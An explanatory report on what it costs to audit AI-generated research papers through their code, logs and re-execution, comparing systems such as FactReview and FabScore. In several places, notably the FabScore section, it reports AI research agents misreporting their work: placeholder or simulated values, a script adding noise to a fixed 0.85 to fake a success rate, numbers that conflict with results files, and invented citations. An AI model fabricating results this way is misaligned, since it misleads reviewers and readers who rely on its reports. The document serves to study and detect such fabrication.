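# What it costs to audit AI-generated research through its code and execution records, and whether audits can keep pace

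## What a trace-level audit involves and what a generated paper costs

An automated research system is a program that takes a topic, sometimes just the name of a field, and returns a finished research paper. Language models choose the question, write the code and draft the text, while ordinary software runs the experiments. Most of these systems work in machine learning and nearby fields, because experiments there are computer programs and need no laboratory. In 2026, the reported cost of one such paper ranges from about thirty cents to just over a thousand dollars.

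Checking a generated paper is a separate expense from producing it. A reader with only the PDF can judge whether the argument is coherent, but can't tell whether the numbers in the tables came from the experiments. Checking that requires the trace, which is the record of a run's code, logs, intermediate results, model messages and discarded experiments. A trace-level audit examines the trace as well as the paper. Whether such audits can keep up with production depends on how their cost compares with the cost of generating the papers.

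### From idea to paper

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) divides its work into four phases. First, a model builds up a set of ideas and searches the literature to discard those that resemble existing work. Second, it runs experiments. Third, it fills in a conference paper template section by section, with up to 20 rounds of literature search for citations. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and merges them into one.

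The experimental phase matters most to an auditor. In the version that starts without human-written code, this phase has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributed). Each stage produces a tree of attempts. For each attempt, a model writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script and labels the attempt "buggy" if it crashes. The system then repairs some buggy attempts and refines some working ones. At the end of the stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next. The result in the paper may therefore be the best of many, and only the trace shows how many there were. For every attempt, the system keeps the script, the plan, any error message, the running time, the measured results, a critique of the code, and the figures with the script that drew them.

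ResearchArena has a simpler layout. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a Cornell team gave three off-the-shelf coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) a research field and some short guidelines, and let them do the rest. The guidelines ask for a workspace roughly like this:

```
idea.json                   hypothesis, and what would refute it
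plan.json                   planned experiments, step by step
exp/baseline/run.py         code for one experiment
exp/baseline/results.json   the numbers it produced
exp/baseline/logs/          output printed during the run
paper.tex                   the manuscript
```

If a step can't run, the agent is supposed to leave a note in that step's folder explaining why. Every number in the manuscript should match a results file exactly. If the agent followed the guidelines, an auditor can trace a number in a table back to the script that produced it.

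The third relevant system is FARS (Fully Automated Research System), from the company Analemma. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing that share work through a common workspace. The system commits each task's output to version control as soon as the task ends, and in its first public run it openly posted hypotheses, plans, code, logs and drafts.

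### Four depths of audit

An auditor checks a paper claim by claim. A claim is one checkable statement, such as a number in a table, and a core claim is one that directly supports the paper's main contribution. An auditor can test claims at four depths, which usually get more expensive in this order.

1. A manuscript-only review judges the paper from its text, tables and figures. Automated reviewers do this for about 50 cents a paper, the price that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives for two such systems.

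2. A static check compares the paper with its code and stored results without running anything. If a table gives an accuracy of 91.2, does the results file contain 91.2? Does the code implement the method that the text describes, and did anyone ever run the baseline in the second row? Zhang and colleagues had agents review papers this way, with read-only access to the workspace so that a reviewer couldn't alter the evidence, and scores fell below those from the manuscript alone.

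3. Re-execution means running the project's code again to see whether it produces the reported results. It can catch something a static check may miss, namely a results file that is itself wrong. Kamran, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-to-Paper*, concede this gap in their own system: if the coding agent falls back on placeholder values, the paper and the results file agree and the automatic comparison finds nothing.

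4. Re-analysis means running new analyses with other defensible choices, to see whether the conclusion holds. Code can run perfectly and still support a conclusion that vanishes under a different, equally reasonable sample or control variable. It's the most expensive depth: the median finance paper in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) took about 88 agents, and sampled runs took a median of 22.4 hours.

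Trace-level audits cover the last three. Some claims will be unverifiable by any of them, because the data are private, the code is missing or the budget runs out. Auditing these claims still costs money but produces no verdict.

### The bill for an audit

An audit uses human time, model tokens and computing, which are best counted separately because they don't rise and fall together. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and providers charge for them by type. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises its own AI use, lists the rates per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as $2.00 for fresh input, $0.20 for input the provider has already cached, and $10.00 for output. An agent in a long session rereads the same files repeatedly, so the cached rate can matter most.

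Token bills don't include computing time. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) gives the example of testing one candidate database design, which took roughly four hours and no tokens. The gap between computing and token use is much wider in materials science. The simulations in *MatHarness* (2026) used roughly 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), while the language model bill was at most a few tens of dollars. An agent could read that project's files cheaply, but rerunning all the simulations would take about as much computing as the first run, and cheaper language models wouldn't reduce that.

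A simple formula puts the pieces together:

$$C = S + n \cdot c + H$$

- $C$ is the total cost of auditing one project.
- $S$ is the set-up cost, which the auditor pays once per project however many claims follow. Building the software environment, fetching the data and working out how the code is organised all belong here.
- $n$ is the number of claims checked.
- $c$ is the cost per claim in tokens and computing. It's small for a static check and can be very large for re-execution.
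- $H$ is the cost of the human time spent on flags, that is, on deciding whether each problem the auditor reports is real.

*Scientist World* (2026) provides some evidence on the size of $S$. It built runnable code repositories from 1,000 published papers with no human review, using a median of 28 million input tokens, 163,000 output tokens and under half a GPU-hour per paper. At the GPT-6 Sol rates above, those tokens would cost about $7 with all the input cached and about $58 with none cached. Building a repository from a paper is harder than installing existing code, so an auditor with a good trace should pay less. But the selection favoured papers that need little computing.

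The formula also shows how sampling and triage, the two usual ways of saving money, affect the cost of an audit. A sampling audit checks a random selection of claims in a paper or papers in a stream. Triage uses cheap signals to decide which papers or claims get an expensive check. When applied to claims, both methods lower $n$ but leave most of $S$ in place. An auditor can avoid $S$ only by skipping whole papers.

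The last term, $H$, depends on the auditor's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the auditor's flags that are real problems. Recall is the share of real problems that the auditor flags. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims and 10 of them are wrong. The auditor flags 12 claims, of which 8 are wrong. Precision is 8/12, or 67%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. The other four flags are false alarms, meaning flags on correct claims, and the auditor misses two errors.

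Now give each flag 15 minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour. Twelve flags take three hours and cost $150. If set-up costs $20 and each of the 100 claims costs ten cents, the machine's part of the bill is only $30. These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the algebra. With $k$ real problems, recall $r$ and precision $p$, the number of flags is

$$\text{flags} = \frac{r \, k}{p}$$

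so halving precision doubles the human bill. In the example, an auditor with the same recall but a precision of one third would raise 24 flags and use up six hours to find the same eight errors. Low recall is expensive in a less visible way: a clean report means little if the auditor misses half of what is there, and anyone who needs a reliable verdict has to pay for a second look.

In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the checks inside their own paper-writing system. They planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material, and the full set of checks caught 33 (92%). Separately, blinded raters judged a sample of the issues that the system's reviewer had raised and confirmed 42 of 57 (74%). The 92% is recall on planted errors and the 74% is precision on naturally occurring flags, so together they don't describe one auditor's performance on one task.

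### The price of production

Four results from 2026 give a sense of what it costs to generate a paper. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who helped create The AI Scientist, estimated that a paper takes about $140 and 15 hours, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. The second and third results come from ResearchArena and FARS. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* describes the fourth, in which finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov mass-produced papers. *Prompt-to-Paper* (July) and *Spark-to-Paper* (August) give newer prices.

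| System | Source | Papers | Price per paper | Time per paper | Tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Scientific American | 3 submitted | about $140 | 15 hours | not given |
| ResearchArena | Zhang and colleagues | 117 | about $9 | 4.1 to 13.0 hours, by agent | not given |
| FARS | Tang and colleagues | 166 | about $1,120 | one every 2.5 hours | 130 million |
| Finance papers | Penn State | 380 | not given | about 2 minutes | not given |
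| Spark-to-Paper | Qian and colleagues | 8 | $8.10 | 3.2 hours | 11.9 million |
| Prompt-to-Paper | Kamran and colleagues | 5 | $0.31 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 million |

The prices differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and a good part of that is accounting.

Clune gives no breakdown of the $140. Qian and colleagues list about $20 to $25 per attempt for an earlier version of the system, so the larger figure may cover several attempts for each usable paper, or more expensive models. Neither figure includes the cost of human work. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and one of their criteria for the final three was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. This check was effectively a trace-level audit, but nobody estimated its cost. Yamada and colleagues note that without the filtering, the same papers would have appeared among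 others, at a greater total cost.

The $9 per paper for ResearchArena is about $1,000 divided by 117 papers. On the project's web page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, the team notes that Claude Code ran on a $200 Max subscription. A subscription can cost far less than the same usage at list prices. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a project that translates research mathematics into machine-checkable form, cost about $1,200 in subscription fees over six months and would have cost $13,681 at list prices. If a similar ratio held for all three agents in ResearchArena, its papers would cost around $100 each at list prices.

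The $9 probably excludes computing too. The reported times add up to roughly 930 machine-hours, which even at a hypothetical 50 cents an hour would cost nearly half the $1,000. The figure also leaves out the time two team members spent inspecting every paper together with its files.

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a FARS paper at about $1,040, based on an earlier reported total of $104,000. Tang and colleagues have since published the full account: 166 papers in 417 hours, for about $186,000 in tokens and GPU cluster fees. That works out to $1,120 a paper, the most complete of these figures. Because it is the whole bill divided by the number of finished papers, it covers projects that never produced a paper, but it excludes the engineering that built the system. The cluster had 160 GPUs, so if all of them were busy throughout, each paper used about 400 GPU-hours. An auditor who re-ran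 everything in a FARS paper could need a similar amount of GPU time, whereas a static check would avoid that computation.

The finance papers were the fastest to produce, but their 12-hour production time covers the least of the research. Before the 12 hours began, Novy-Marx and Velikov had searched accounting data for patterns that predict stock returns, found more than 30,000 candidates and cut them down to 95. A website that Velikov had built turned each one into a template report with the results already in it. The language model then named the signals and wrote four papers about each, with four different theories to explain the same result. An auditor therefore faces 380 manuscripts but only 95 sets of results, all produced by the same procedure. If the code is available, as it is here, the auditor can set it up once for the whole batch. The auditor would still have to check the 380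 competing explanations, which the results files can't settle.

Judging by the two newer systems, the tokens for a simple computational paper now seem to cost less than ten dollars, and much of that already goes to checking. In *Spark-to-Paper*, a single-pass draft costs $0.66, and the automatic checks and reviews, with the extra work they trigger, add about $7.50. Kamran and colleagues report a cost of 31 cents using cheap DeepSeek models, but they estimate tokens from the length of the visible text, which would miss any hidden reasoning. A human reader described references as fake in two of their five manuscripts, although the system's own citation check had passed all five.

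Costs rise when a system does more work on each paper. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes a rejected paper through five rounds of review, new experiments and rewriting. They put the cost at about $65 and nine GPU-hours a paper, with most of the money spent on model use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents, run on subscriptions totaling $800 a month, that went from an empty repository to a paper draft in little more than a day. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the humans could read in a week.

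Failed runs can raise the cost of a result far more than the choice of model does. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports 250 experiment attempts, five for each of 50 ideas hand-picked by an expert, at an average of $4.23 each. Tang and colleagues count six resulting discoveries that passed both internal and external validation. The whole batch cost about $1,060, so each validated discovery cost about $176, some forty times the cost of an attempt, excluding pay for the expert and the validators. Human labour similarly raises the cost of cheap manuscripts. An independent test of the first AI Scientist, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found that each manuscript cost $6 and took about 3.5 hours of mostly undergraduate time, excluding five hours of installation.

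A lab that wants good papers should divide its spending by the number of good papers. In the FARS review, only 16 of 140 papers had a mean score that reached the acceptance threshold, which works out to nearly $10,000 for each of them. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which 16 those are has to deal with all 140, so the price of an audit should be compared with the lower figure, the cost per paper produced.

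The same review gives a first indication of how quickly people can audit generated papers. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers with research experience, gave them each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and required them to check the manuscript against these. FARS wrote its 166 papers in a little over 17 days. Fifty-five reviewers took just over three weeks to review 140 of them, and 45 of those papers had only one reviewer.

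## Reading the paper compared with checking its code: the FactReview study

AI can review a manuscript cheaply. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) produced an AI review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviews cost less than $1 per paper and that the whole batch took under 24 hours.

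A benchmark from November 2026 gives finer detail. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve reviewing systems on them. The systems with metered billing cost between $0.34 and $2.41 a paper. The most expensive was the team's own, Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and recomputes numbers in Python. These are the results for the astrophysics papers:

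| Reviewer | Price per paper | Time per paper | Planted errors found | Flags on clean papers judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call, short request | $0.45 | about 1 min | 12% to 61%, by model | 1% to 9% |
| One model call, long instructions | $0.55 | about 2 min | 37% to 61% | 3% to 6% |
| Claude Code, short request | $0.33 | 1.4 min | 29% | 7% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | $1.73 | 8.7 min | 61% | 4% |
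| Skepthical | $2.41 | about 24 min | 71% | 3% |

The prices for single calls are averages over three providers, and those for Claude Code are list prices converted from a flat subscription. When given a 27-word request for a referee report, Claude Code read the PDF and replied. When given almost 6,000 words of instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check the arithmetic, which cost about five times as much and took about six times as long, and it found twice as many errors. A better model, GPT-5.5, got the same result for less money, finding 61% of the errors in a single call with the short request.

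With a 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 reached 69%, which was not statistically different from Skepthical's result. But 17% of its flags on clean papers were false, which adds to the cost of human review.

### What logs and code add

A reader could in principle catch all the planted errors, such as a flipped sign or percentages that add up to more than 100, from the manuscript or its references. The benchmark therefore leaves out faults that only the trace would reveal.

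Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much access to logs and code improves an auditor's accuracy. They took projects from two automated research systems and looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only the runs that scored best on the test data. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, planting the rarer faults themselves by editing code and logs. Their auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, since the code shows directly how a project split its data.

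False alarms were still common: the auditor flagged 44% of the clean cases from the paper alone and 30% with full access. If one project in ten had a given fault, an auditor with the full-access rates would raise about 35 flags per 100 projects, and only 8 of them would be real. Across all four tests, a project with none of the faults would have about a 77% chance of getting at least one flag, if the tests' errors are independent.

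Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond the Text* when they adapted the same auditor to a newer model and a new task. The task was to find mismatches between each project's report and its code in 96 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. Manual checking had found mismatches in 28 of them. The adapted auditor caught all 28 but was right about only 31% of the repositories overall, which implies that it flagged 94. The scores of ReAgent, the team's own auditor, imply 39 flags, of which 23 were real. The comparison is a bit unfair because Luo and colleagues had designed their auditor for other faults. But a person following up the flags would open 94 repositories with the adapted auditor and 39 with ReAgent, and that difference would probably matter more than any difference in token costs.

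### How FactReview works

FactReview is a system that reviews a paper claim by claim and runs its code where it can. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated, and reported what the automated review cost and how long people took to review papers with the system's help.

The process starts with a language model, which reads the paper's full text and lists every claim that someone could check on its own, splitting a sentence when its parts need different evidence. The system confirms that each claim's source passage appears in the paper, marks core claims, and tags each claim with the kinds of evidence it needs. For the 60 papers that human annotators went through completely, the final lists hold 7,300 claims, or about 122 a paper.

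Four agents then check the claims, each using one type of evidence. The literature agent searches for earlier work that undercuts a claim of novelty, and checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. The theory agent redoes derivations. The code agent compares the described method with the repository without running the code. The experiment agent checks whether each empirical conclusion is backed by an experiment and whether the comparisons are fair.

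For claims that require running code, the experiment agent writes an execution plan listing candidate commands, the values in the paper and the type of run (evaluation, analysis or training). Plans for core claims take priority, and ties go to plans that can start immediately. Because training is expensive, FactReview trains a model only for a core claim whose plan fits the budget. A person approves the plans and their estimated cost before anything runs.

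If a run crashes, the execution agent may fix software versions, file paths or launch settings, but it may not alter the experiment. It gets at most three rounds of repair. A completed run counts as evidence only if

$$(d_o, m_o, \theta_o) = (d_c, m_c, \theta_c)$$

where $d$ is the dataset, $m$ the metric and $\theta$ the evaluated model, for the output $o$ and the claim $c$. Without a rule like this, an audit can condemn a sound paper. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), the organisers of a reproduction project at another conference, ICML 2026, withdrew a claim that a result was wrong after noticing that they had compared running times in different units.

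Finally, each claim gets one of four labels. "Supported" means the evidence is sufficient. "Flawed" means no reasonable explanation would justify the claim, and "Questioned" means the authors might be able to answer the doubt. "Unverified" means the evidence is insufficient to decide. A model assesses each piece of evidence, and then an ordinary program applies fixed rules to choose the label. By default, "Supported" requires $n \geq \lceil 2m/3 \rceil$ and no unresolved contradiction, where $m$ is the number of checks that apply to the claim and $n$ is the number that return sufficient support.

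Using a program for this last step adds almost nothing to the cost and reduces the share of problem claims (those that annotators had labelled Flawed or Questioned) that come out as Supported. When Yue and colleagues had a model apply the same rules to the same evidence instead, that share rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. It was 15.3% for Codex, a general coding agent with the same instructions and budget.

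One test paper, which describes a system that generates 3D city scenes from text instructions, shows how the steps combine. FactReview extracted 116 claims from it, and the code agent found that the program chose its rendering prompts from a fixed set of descriptions. FactReview then planned seven experiments, of which one completed at first and three after two rounds of repair. One of the three ran the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. FactReview labelled the claim of text control "Questioned". The run strengthened the evidence, but the code agent had already pointed to the problem by reading some files.

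Every system in the comparison was limited to 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper. When either ran out, the system kept its finished findings and left the remaining claims Unverified. Ten million input tokens would cost between $2 and $20 at the GPT-6 Sol rates given earlier, depending on how many the provider had cached. The time limit is probably more restrictive, because it includes running the code. FactReview had one GPU, so it could use at most one GPU-hour on a paper, whereas a FARS paper may have used around 400. An audit under this time limit can re-evaluate a saved model but can rarely repeat its training.

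### What a FactReview audit costs

Model calls cost $3.20 a paper, averaged over all 300 papers:

| Work | Cost per paper |
|---|---|
| Literature checks | $1.17 |
| Theory and experimental design checks | $0.83 |
| Code analysis and coordination of runs | $0.54 |
| Writing the report | $0.38 |
| Claim extraction | $0.28 |

At about 122 claims a paper, this cost is less than three cents a claim. It's not much more than the $2.41 for Skepthical. That isn't surprising, because 272 of the 300 papers came without code, so FactReview could only read them.

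The second average, $14.40, covers only the 14 papers where at least one experiment completed. It consists of $4.10 in model calls and $10.30 in computing, including failed attempts and repairs on those papers. The $3.20 average excludes computing, and the $14.40 average excludes another 14 papers that had code but never completed an experiment, so the difference between them is not the cost of adding re-execution to a typical paper. Any computing used on those other 14 papers appears in neither average. The $10.30 looks high for at most an hour on one GPU, so an auditor with cheaper machines might pay less.

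### How rarely the code ran

Most of the 28 papers with code dropped out before producing anything useful:

| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code repository available | 28 |
| Data and other resources available, software environment working | 19 |
| At least one experiment completed | 14 |
| Target number recovered from the output | 11 |
| Result matched the conditions of the claim | 8 |

Missing resources were the most common obstacle and affected 11 papers. Of 56 planned experiments, 24 gave valid evidence without any repair. The first round of repairs added seven, the second four and the third one, so an auditor short of money could stop after two rounds and lose very little evidence.

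The 14 papers with a completed experiment cost about $202 in total, an average of $14.40 each. Eight of them yielded valid evidence, so the average cost per paper with valid evidence was at least $25.

Yue and colleagues repeated the analysis of the 28 papers without running the code. The share of sound claims labelled Supported fell from 80.0% to 76.8%, and the share of problem claims labelled Supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0%. These papers contain 680 sound claims and 510 problem claims, so running the code corrected roughly 30 verdicts. The runs cost at least $144 in computing, or nearly $5 per correction.

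Literature checks cost much less per extra problem detected, at about 80 cents. Removing them lowered the share of problem claims that FactReview detected by 14.6 percentage points, or about 445 problems across the 300 papers, and the checks cost about $351 in total. However, the two kinds of check find different problems. A literature search can show that an idea is old but not that a results table is invented, so someone worried mainly about fabrication may still find $5 cheap.

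AI-generated research isn't necessarily easier to run. Shen and colleagues started with 188 AutoSOTA repositories and set aside 92 as unverifiable, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. ReAgent got experiments to run in 76% of the other 96, or about 73 repositories, which is 39% of the original 188.

The code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 repositories, but in eight of those 33 it did something other than what the report described. An auditor who only re-ran the code would have passed all eight. ReAgent's static check caught seven of them.

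### Reviewing with and without the report

The human study used 36 papers and 10 participants, all master's or PhD students with some reviewing experience. Three different people reviewed each paper: one unaided, one with a report from Codex and one with a report from FactReview. Review time ran from opening the paper to submitting the review, so it included reading the report and checking its evidence. Adjudicators who didn't know which condition a review came from counted how many issues from a reference list it had found.

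| Condition | Minutes per paper | Issues found | Minutes per issue | Hours per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 1,593 |
| With a Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 562 |
| With a FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 413 |

FactReview saved about 1,180 hours of reading per 1,000 papers for $3,200 in model calls. Most of the saving came from having any machine report at all, as the Codex row shows. FactReview's advantage over Codex was mainly in the number of issues found.

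The unaided pace is plausible, if a little fast. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganising peer review, assumes two hours for a full review, or 2,000 hours per 1,000 papers. It also reports 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewing each submission once with FactReview's help would take about 12,700 hours, a little over six years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $98,000 in model calls.

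Most of the cost is still human time. At the $50 an hour used in the earlier example, an unaided review costs about $80 and an assisted one about $24, of which $21 is the reader's time. The tokens for a simple generated paper cost less than $10, so even an assisted review costs more than twice as much as generating the paper.

It isn't clear how much of the time saving relates to code. The 36 papers came from the 60 with complete claim inventories, and only 12 of those 60 had code. At least two thirds of the papers in the timed study therefore had no code to inspect or run, and the reports on them drew on the literature, the derivations and the experimental design. The 413 hours mostly reflect the time needed for well-informed manuscript review. The study didn't time anyone inspecting a repository by hand, so it doesn't show how long a person would take to do a trace-level audit without automated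 help.

The students may also differ from the people who would do this work in practice. An experienced reviewer might need less than 95.6 minutes unaided, so the report would save less time, or might distrust the report and spend longer checking it. Only eight of the 36 papers were AI-generated, and such papers may take longer because they have more problems and so more flags to read. In the full test set, annotators labelled 56% of the claims they could resolve in AI-generated papers as Flawed or Questioned, compared with 30% for papers accepted at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

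Yue and colleagues prepared the reports in advance, so the 24.8 minutes leave out up to an hour of machine time per paper. This matters little for cost, because machines can process many papers in parallel. The timing also leaves out the minutes someone spent approving execution plans, which could add up for a large batch.

The reference list of issues is a more serious concern. Annotators started from claims that FactReview's own extraction step had proposed, then removed bad entries and added missing ones. An unaided reviewer got no credit for finding a real problem outside the list, while a reviewer with the FactReview report was reading about claims that were likely to be on it. The count of 9.4 against 5.6 therefore probably overstates the difference.

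Two other results help to judge how large the bias is. When Yue and colleagues used concerns from public peer reviews instead of their own list, FactReview still recovered more than Codex (74.6% against 68.3%), so its lead over Codex seems real. But its reports covered only 77.2% of the confirmed issues that participants had found by reading without its help.

The annotation counts also suggest that the assisted reviewers were selective. The test set contains 3,050 problem claims, of which at most 1,683 come from the 240 partly annotated papers. That leaves at least 1,367 for the 60 fully annotated papers, or about 23 each. FactReview detected 77% of the problem claims in those 60, so a typical report would have listed at least 17 real problems, plus some false alarms. Reviewers passed along an average of 9.4. They may have sensibly skipped minor points, but in that case 24.8 minutes is the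 time they took to assess only part of the report.

Specialists who had to rule on every criticism worked much more slowly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals, some by human reviewers and some by AI reviewers that could also read any submitted code. Two people rated 908 of the criticisms, so the 469 hours of work come to about 7.3 minutes per rating. At that pace, ruling on 9.4 issues per paper takes 68 minutes, or about 1,140 hours per 1,000 papers. Ruling on 17 takes just over two hours, longer than the students spent reviewing a paper unaided. The scientists had more to do, since they had to get to know long papers and also rate how significant each criticism was. A careful specialist handling the same 9.4 issues would probably need between 413 and 1,140 hours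 per 1,000 papers.

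## Checking every reported number in 144 AI-generated papers: FabScore

Most papers in the FactReview study came without code. In *FabScore*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used only papers that had code. Their system, also called FabScore, checks only a paper's reported results. They ran it on 144 AI-generated papers and obtained verdicts on 6,978 claims, or about 48 a paper.

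FabScore defines a claim as a number in a table, a numerical result in the text of the results section, or a figure. Its extraction instructions exclude captions, settings that the researchers chose (such as the number of training rounds) and statements without a number, and they count a result only once if the text repeats the table. These rules explain why FabScore finds 48 claims per paper where FactReview found about 122. A clean FabScore result therefore gives no information about a paper's novelty, citations or reasoning.

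Chen and colleagues call a claim "fabricated" when the paper conflicts with the project's data, code or results. The word doesn't imply intent, since bugs and copying slips also count, so "mismatch" is a more neutral name. In a data mismatch, the code uses different data from what the paper describes. In an experiment mismatch, the code doesn't follow the described procedure. In a result mismatch, the procedure is right but the reported number is wrong. If several apply, FabScore uses the first in that order.

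### Four stages, with execution last

A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run commands, does the work in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent reads the paper and lists the claims.
2. **Static check.** It settles as many claims as it can from the code and stored results.
3. **Execution.** For each remaining claim that the code could plausibly test, the agent runs the relevant experiment.
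4. **Verdict.** Each claim ends up as verified, as one of the three kinds of mismatch, or as one of two kinds of unverifiable claim (no relevant code, or too little evidence).

The order saves money because the static check handles all the claims in one session, while FabScore starts a separate agent session for every claim that reaches the third stage. In each of those sessions, the agent has to familiarize itself with the paper and the repository again, and may have to wait for an experiment to finish.

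Suppose a paper has $n$ claims and the static check settles all but $m$ of them. If a static check costs $c_s$ per claim and an execution session costs $c_e$, the two stages together cost $n c_s + m c_e$, whereas executing every claim would cost $n c_e$. Checking statically first is cheaper whenever

$$\frac{n-m}{n} > \frac{c_s}{c_e}$$

that is, whenever the share of claims it settles exceeds the ratio of the two prices. With invented prices of 5 cents and $1, the static check pays for itself once it settles more than 5% of the claims. If it settled 40 out of 48, the bill would be $10.40 instead of $48.

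Other instructions reduce computation in the execution stage. The agent must look for usable output from earlier sessions before it runs anything, and then run the smallest command that tests the claim. It also adds its findings to a progress file for later sessions. In one example, a single command trains models on four datasets with three random seeds each, and those 12 runs could help check many claims.

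Some rules, however, raise costs. If the repository contains code that could test a claim directly, the agent should normally send the claim to execution, even when the files already suggest a mismatch. A saved image of a graph doesn't count as evidence for a figure unless the agent finds or regenerates the underlying data. If an intermediate file is missing, the agent has to try to recreate it, which could mean retraining a model.

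Projects without logs are therefore likely to need more of the expensive stage, and such projects are common. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of automated research systems release their code but only 38% release random seeds and traces.

Chen and colleagues don't report tokens, money or running time per paper, and neither does the documentation in the *FabScore* repository. They also don't report how many claims the static check settled, so the actual saving is unknown. The software can stop after the static check, so another auditor could measure the tokens, money and running time each part takes.

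### Half the claims checked out

FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, found 28.8% unverifiable and judged 21.2% to be mismatches. The results differed greatly between sources. Besides FARS and a 2024 version of The AI Scientist, the papers came from MLR-Agent, a simpler system by some of the same researchers, and from Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference that required each paper's main author to be an AI system.

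| Source | Papers | Claims per paper | Verified | Unverifiable | Mismatch | Papers with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 42 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 18 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 90 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 51 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
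| FARS | 30 | 45 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 48 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

*FabScore* states in its text that MLR-Agent has the highest mismatch rate of any source, but its chart shows a slightly higher rate for the rejected conference papers.

The accepted conference papers are the worst value for an auditor because they have the most claims per paper, and more than two thirds of those claims are unverifiable. These 27 papers account for over 80% of the unverifiable claims in the study. If every claim cost the same to check, a definite verdict would cost about three times as much for these papers as for FARS papers. Their low mismatch rate is misleading because it includes the unverifiable claims in the total. Among the claims that FabScore could settle, 37% were mismatches.

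FARS has the opposite pattern. Its writing agents compare numbers with the stored results before finishing a paper, and FabScore found mismatches in only three of 30 papers. But human reviewers recruited by Tang and colleagues flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 FARS papers (27.9%). They were also looking for invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments, which FabScore doesn't directly check for. So checking every number may be quite cheap for a system like FARS, but an audit also needs to check for these other problems.

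### Most mismatches are visible without running the code

Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the mismatches by cause. Of the 206 result mismatches, 85.9% (about 177) conflicted with a log or results file already in the repository. The agent found another 10.2% (about 21) by re-running the code and getting a different number, and 2.9% were mathematically impossible.

In one FARS paper, for example, a table reports a change of about 10 percentage points, while the project's results file records 2.2. Finding this error requires checking only that file. An ordinary program could make some of these comparisons without a language model, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests such a checker against human labels. It studies misattributed numbers, which a simple search would miss. If a paper credits one model with another model's score, a program that only searched the logs for the number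 would find it and pass it.

Experiment mismatches were much more common, with 1,174 cases, or nearly four fifths of the total. In 44.6% of them, the code replaced part of the experiment with a simulation or fixed values. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal, but its evaluation script computed the rate by adding random noise to a fixed 0.85. Wrong formulas accounted for another 24.0%, and missing or out-of-order steps for 18.8%. An auditor can usually see faults like these by reading the code.

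The mismatches that most clearly call for running the code are about 21 failed reproductions and about 41 cases in which a bug broke the experiment, together about 4% of the 1,479 mismatches. This fits the FactReview result, where running the code changed few verdicts. Running the code may matter more for confirming sound claims, since a correct number with no stored result can't be verified any other way.

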